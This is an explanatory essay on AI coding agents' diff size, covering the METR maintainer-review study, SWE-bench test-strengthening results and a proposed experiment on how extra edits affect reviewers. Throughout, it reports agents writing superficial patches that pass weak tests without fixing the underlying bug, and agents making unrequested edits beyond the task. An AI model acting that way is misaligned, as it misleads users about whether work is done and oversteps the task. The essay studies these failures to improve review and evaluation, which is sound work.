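Suppose a customer's basket comes to 50 euros, enough for free shipping, but the shop's program calculates 49.99999999999999 because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. The program then charges for shipping. An agent could lower the free-shipping limit in the code from 50 to 49.99. The diff would have two changed lines, and the fix would pass the shop's tests for orders of 49, 50 and 80 euros.

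But orders of 49.99 euros would now ship free, and the rounding error could still affect refunds and tax. It would be better to store every price as a whole number of cents, which means editing every file that handles money.

Agents do make fixes that are too narrow. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a research roadmap, cites evidence that agents, unlike human developers, often wrote superficial patches confined to one file. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bug in seaborn, a Python charting library, that made curve fitting fail when the data had missing values. The test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values, so an incomplete patch by an IBM agent passed.

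Faulty patches pass tests often enough to change benchmark results. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by targeting code that the existing tests didn't cover. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis of three agents in which 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. But a faulty patch may do too much or too little, so these figures alone don't justify longer diffs.

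Project maintainers' judgments show both kinds of failure. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. Because maintainers sometimes reject good work, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and accepted 68%. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

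The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or had bugs of their own. The news site The Decoder reports that many rejections were for functional errors like these, which left the underlying problem unfixed. Other patches changed unrelated code and broke it, which is the harm people have in mind when they link small diffs to correctness. Others had poor code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's standards.

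GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models in the study. It also over-edited the most of the eight models compared earlier, which suggests that maintainers dislike the over-editing that Zhu and colleagues measured. METR probably understates the harm from unrequested edits, because its staff removed leftover debugging files from the patches before the maintainers saw them.

The study also gave the agents only one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

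These cases are good reasons not to reward the shortest diff that passes the tests. They are weaker reasons to tolerate over-editing, because storing prices in cents isn't over-editing if no smaller change would fix the rounding error.

Preventive cleanup is harder to judge. Suppose an agent fixes the free-shipping rule in both the checkout and the basket page, then replaces the two copies with one shared function. The fix didn't require the shared function, but with two copies, someone might later update one and forget the other. If the replacement has a 5% chance of introducing a fault now and a 20% chance of preventing an equally bad one later, the longer diff is better for correctness.

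### Reasons that have nothing to do with faults

Even with a perfect checker, smaller changes would have some advantages, such as a more readable history. Programmers can look up which change last touched a line and read its explanation. If an agent later renames "total" throughout the shipping function, someone who looks up why orders of exactly 50 euros ship free will find the rename first and have to search further back. An AI system can do this search quickly, so the advantage may matter less in future.

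Small changes are also easier to reverse, and people sometimes reverse changes that have no faults. The shop's owner might decide that free shipping at exactly 50 euros costs too much. If the fix is a separate change, undoing it takes one command. If the change also renamed variables and moved functions, undoing it would discard that tidying and could conflict with later code.

Extra edits can also conflict with other work. If one agent renames a variable while another edits the same lines, someone has to merge the two versions by hand or ask an agent to. A team that runs many agents at once would face these conflicts more often.

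Some of these benefits come more from a change having one purpose than from it being short. A 900-line feature is easy to undo if the change contains nothing else and no later code depends on it. Conflicts with other people's work depend more on how many lines and files a change touches than on its purpose. So a person with a perfect checker might still want changes to be small and have one purpose.

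### An experiment to separate the effects

Researchers could start with real changes in which an agent fixed a bug and made unrequested edits, then make a second version of each with the same fix but none of the extra edits. The agent, task and instructions would be the same for both versions, so neither a harder task nor a helpful prompt could explain a difference between them.

They would first count the faults that the extra edits introduced. They could run both versions on a wide range of inputs and ask people who know the project to judge every difference in behaviour. Any fault that appears only in the longer version came from the extra edits. The count would also include the benefit of useful cleanup, because the extra edits fixed any fault that appears only in the shorter version.

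To measure how well reviewers catch faults, the researchers would then repair any faults in the extra edits, plant the same defect in the requested fix in both versions, and give each reviewer one version at random. The versions would differ only in the amount of correct code around the defect. If reviewers found the defect less often in the longer version, the extra lines would be the cause.

A third version could test whether the purpose of the extra lines matters. It would have as many extra lines as the second, but they would all belong to one unrequested feature instead of several unrelated edits. The two kinds of extra code would have to be about equally easy to skim.

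In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) ran a review experiment with known defects. They divided 48 participants into two groups and showed one group information about the risk of each change, such as how often the file had had bugs. That group found more of the defects.

Extra lines may have a smaller effect, which would take more people to detect. Researchers would need about 64 reviews per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in effectiveness from 59% to 35%, the gap between jEdit's small and large changes. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%, they would need about 170 per group. They could also give the same material to AI reviewers, since hundreds of AI reviews would be cheap.

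If the extra edits rarely introduce faults but people miss more of the planted defects when those edits are included, small diffs matter mainly for oversight. A team whose AI reviewers catch as many defects in long diffs as in short ones could worry less about length. If the extra edits often introduce faults, teams should discourage them whether people or AI review the code. To find out whether leaving out the cleanup causes bugs later, researchers would have to follow both versions for a year or more as programmers build on them.
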